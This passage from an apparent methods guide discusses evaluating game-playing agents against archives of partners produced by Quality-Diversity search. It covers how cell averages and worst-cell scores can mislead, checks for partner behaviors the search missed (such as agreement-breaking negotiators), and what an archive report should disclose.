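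This makes Extract-ME a sensible first choice for a noisy search, but all of these experiments used robots or mathematical test functions. *Benchmark tasks for Quality-Diversity applied to Uncertain domains* (Flageat, Grillotti and Cully, 2023) offers eight small tasks with different kinds of uncertainty, again based on a robot arm. In a game, much of the uncertainty comes from the co-player, and these tests do not show how well the methods handle that. The designer still needs to test the final elites in new games, whichever method produced them.

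### Averages over cells

Once the partners are reliable, the evaluator pairs the tested agent with them and may want to summarize the results in one number. Suppose agent A scores 0.9 with every partner whose descriptor value is below 0.5 and 0.3 with every partner above it, while agent B scores 0.6 with the first group and 0.5 with the second. All ten cells of the grid are filled, but its designer can choose how many of them cover each half of the descriptor range.

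| Cells below and above 0.5 | Mean of agent A | Mean of agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 2 and 8 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

Both agents behave the same way in every row, but A's mean ranges from 0.42 to 0.78, and B overtakes A in the second row. A designer can produce such a result unintentionally by using narrower intervals in one half of the range, for instance to get more detail there.

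Empty cells also shift the mean. If the search fills all five cells below 0.5 but only two of the five above, A's mean rises from 0.60 to 0.73, so the agent looks better because the search failed to find difficult partners.

The score in the worst cell is 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B in every row of the table, so it is more stable than the mean, but it can still miss failures. If an agent fails only with partners that demand between 0.50 and 0.52, the cell from 0.50 to 0.60 may hold an elite at 0.58, which would not reveal the failure. The lowest measured score also tends to be partly bad luck. If an agent's true score is the same with 100 partners and each measurement has a standard error of 0.27, the lowest measured score will be about 0.7 points too low. The evaluator should therefore find the worst cells with one set of games and report their scores from another.

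A report should therefore show the agent's score in every cell, along with the worst cells, so that readers can see A's sudden drop at 0.5. If it includes a mean, it should give the weights. With $s_c$ as the agent's score in cell $c$ and $w_c$ as the weight of that cell, the mean is

$$\sum_c w_c s_c, \qquad \sum_c w_c = 1.$$

Equal weights suit a comparison on one fixed grid. An estimate of ordinary performance should weight each kind of partner by how often the agent will meet it. If 90 percent of A's real partners fall below 0.5, its expected score is 0.84, provided the elites play like the real partners in their cells.

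### Checks for missing behavior

Even an accurate map contains only the partners that the search produced and kept. Four checks can reveal some of what is missing.

| Check | Status |
|---|---|
| Measure coverage on descriptors that the search did not use | Tried in published work, including PLAN-QD |
| Repeat the search with other descriptors | Tried for robot gaits and human-robot scenarios; its use to look for missing test partners is a proposal |
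| Compare candidates from the same cell | Tried on Hanabi elites from different runs; comparing rejected candidates is a proposal |
| Plant a known kind of partner | Proposal, based on how the algorithm works |

For the first check, the evaluator should choose measures with no built-in link to the search's descriptors. If an archive is sorted by demand and concession, the share of agreements kept is a good choice. If 190 of 200 elites keep nearly all their agreements, testing with the archive can show little about how an agent responds to cheating. It also helps to look at measures in pairs, as Srikanth and colleagues did. The ten partners that cheat may all make high demands, in which case the agent would never be tested against a cheater that makes modest ones.

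Repeating the search with different descriptors can uncover weaknesses that the original descriptors missed. The evaluator runs the tested agent with partners from both archives and compares its worst results. If its lowest score is 0.5 with competent partners from the first archive and 0.2 with equally competent partners from the second, the first search missed partners that expose a serious weakness. Runs with the same descriptors also differ, so the evaluator needs several runs with each set to tell whether the descriptors caused the gap. Similar results are only weak evidence that the first search was thorough, because both sets may omit the same trait.

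Partners from the same cell should present the tested agent with roughly the same challenge. In Hanabi, elites from the same cell in different runs chose the same action in most situations. An evaluator could also have the tested agent play with each of these elites and compare its scores. If its scores differ by 0.05 on average between partners from the same cell, and by 0.30 between partners from different cells, the cell is a good predictor of the challenge the agent will face. A same-cell difference of 0.25 would make it a poor predictor.

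Comparing only the elites can give false reassurance, because every run may discard the same kind of partner. For example, the agreement breaker described earlier loses its cell every time if fitness is joint payoff. The search should save a random sample of the candidates that lose in each cell. Saving five per cell on a 400-cell grid adds at most 2,000 candidates, which take little storage. The evaluator can then drop the incompetent ones and test the agent with the rest.

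To plant a partner, someone who did not choose the descriptors writes one with a known behavior. It might negotiate just like one of the elites but break its agreements. The designer adds it to a separate run of the search, so that its descendants do not get into the main archive, and checks at the end whether that run's archive still contains it or a partner like it. If it lost its cell to a partner that keeps its agreements, the search needs another descriptor. If it had a cell to itself but scored below the minimum, the problem is the fitness measure or the minimum.

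A single planted partner could survive only because it landed in an empty cell. A better test is to write one for each of, say, 20 levels of concession and count how many survive. If 17 lose their cells to partners that keep their agreements, the main archive probably contains few cheaters even if the search produced many. Planting does not show whether the search would have produced such partners on its own, and it tests only for behavior that someone has thought of. The evaluator can add the lost partners to the test pool and label them as handwritten.

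### What to disclose

A report on an archive should include:

- the descriptors with their ranges and intervals, and the probe partners or other co-players used to measure them
- the fitness measure and any minimum score
- the number of runs, candidates and games per candidate, with random seeds and the versions of any language models
- the number of filled cells, what coverage divides by, and the result of a simple baseline
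- each elite's fitness and descriptor from fresh games, and how many elites changed cells
- the tested agent's score in every cell, fresh results for the worst cells, and the weights behind any mean
- the checks for missing behavior, including which planted partners the archive lost
- the partners themselves, so that others can measure traits the designer left out
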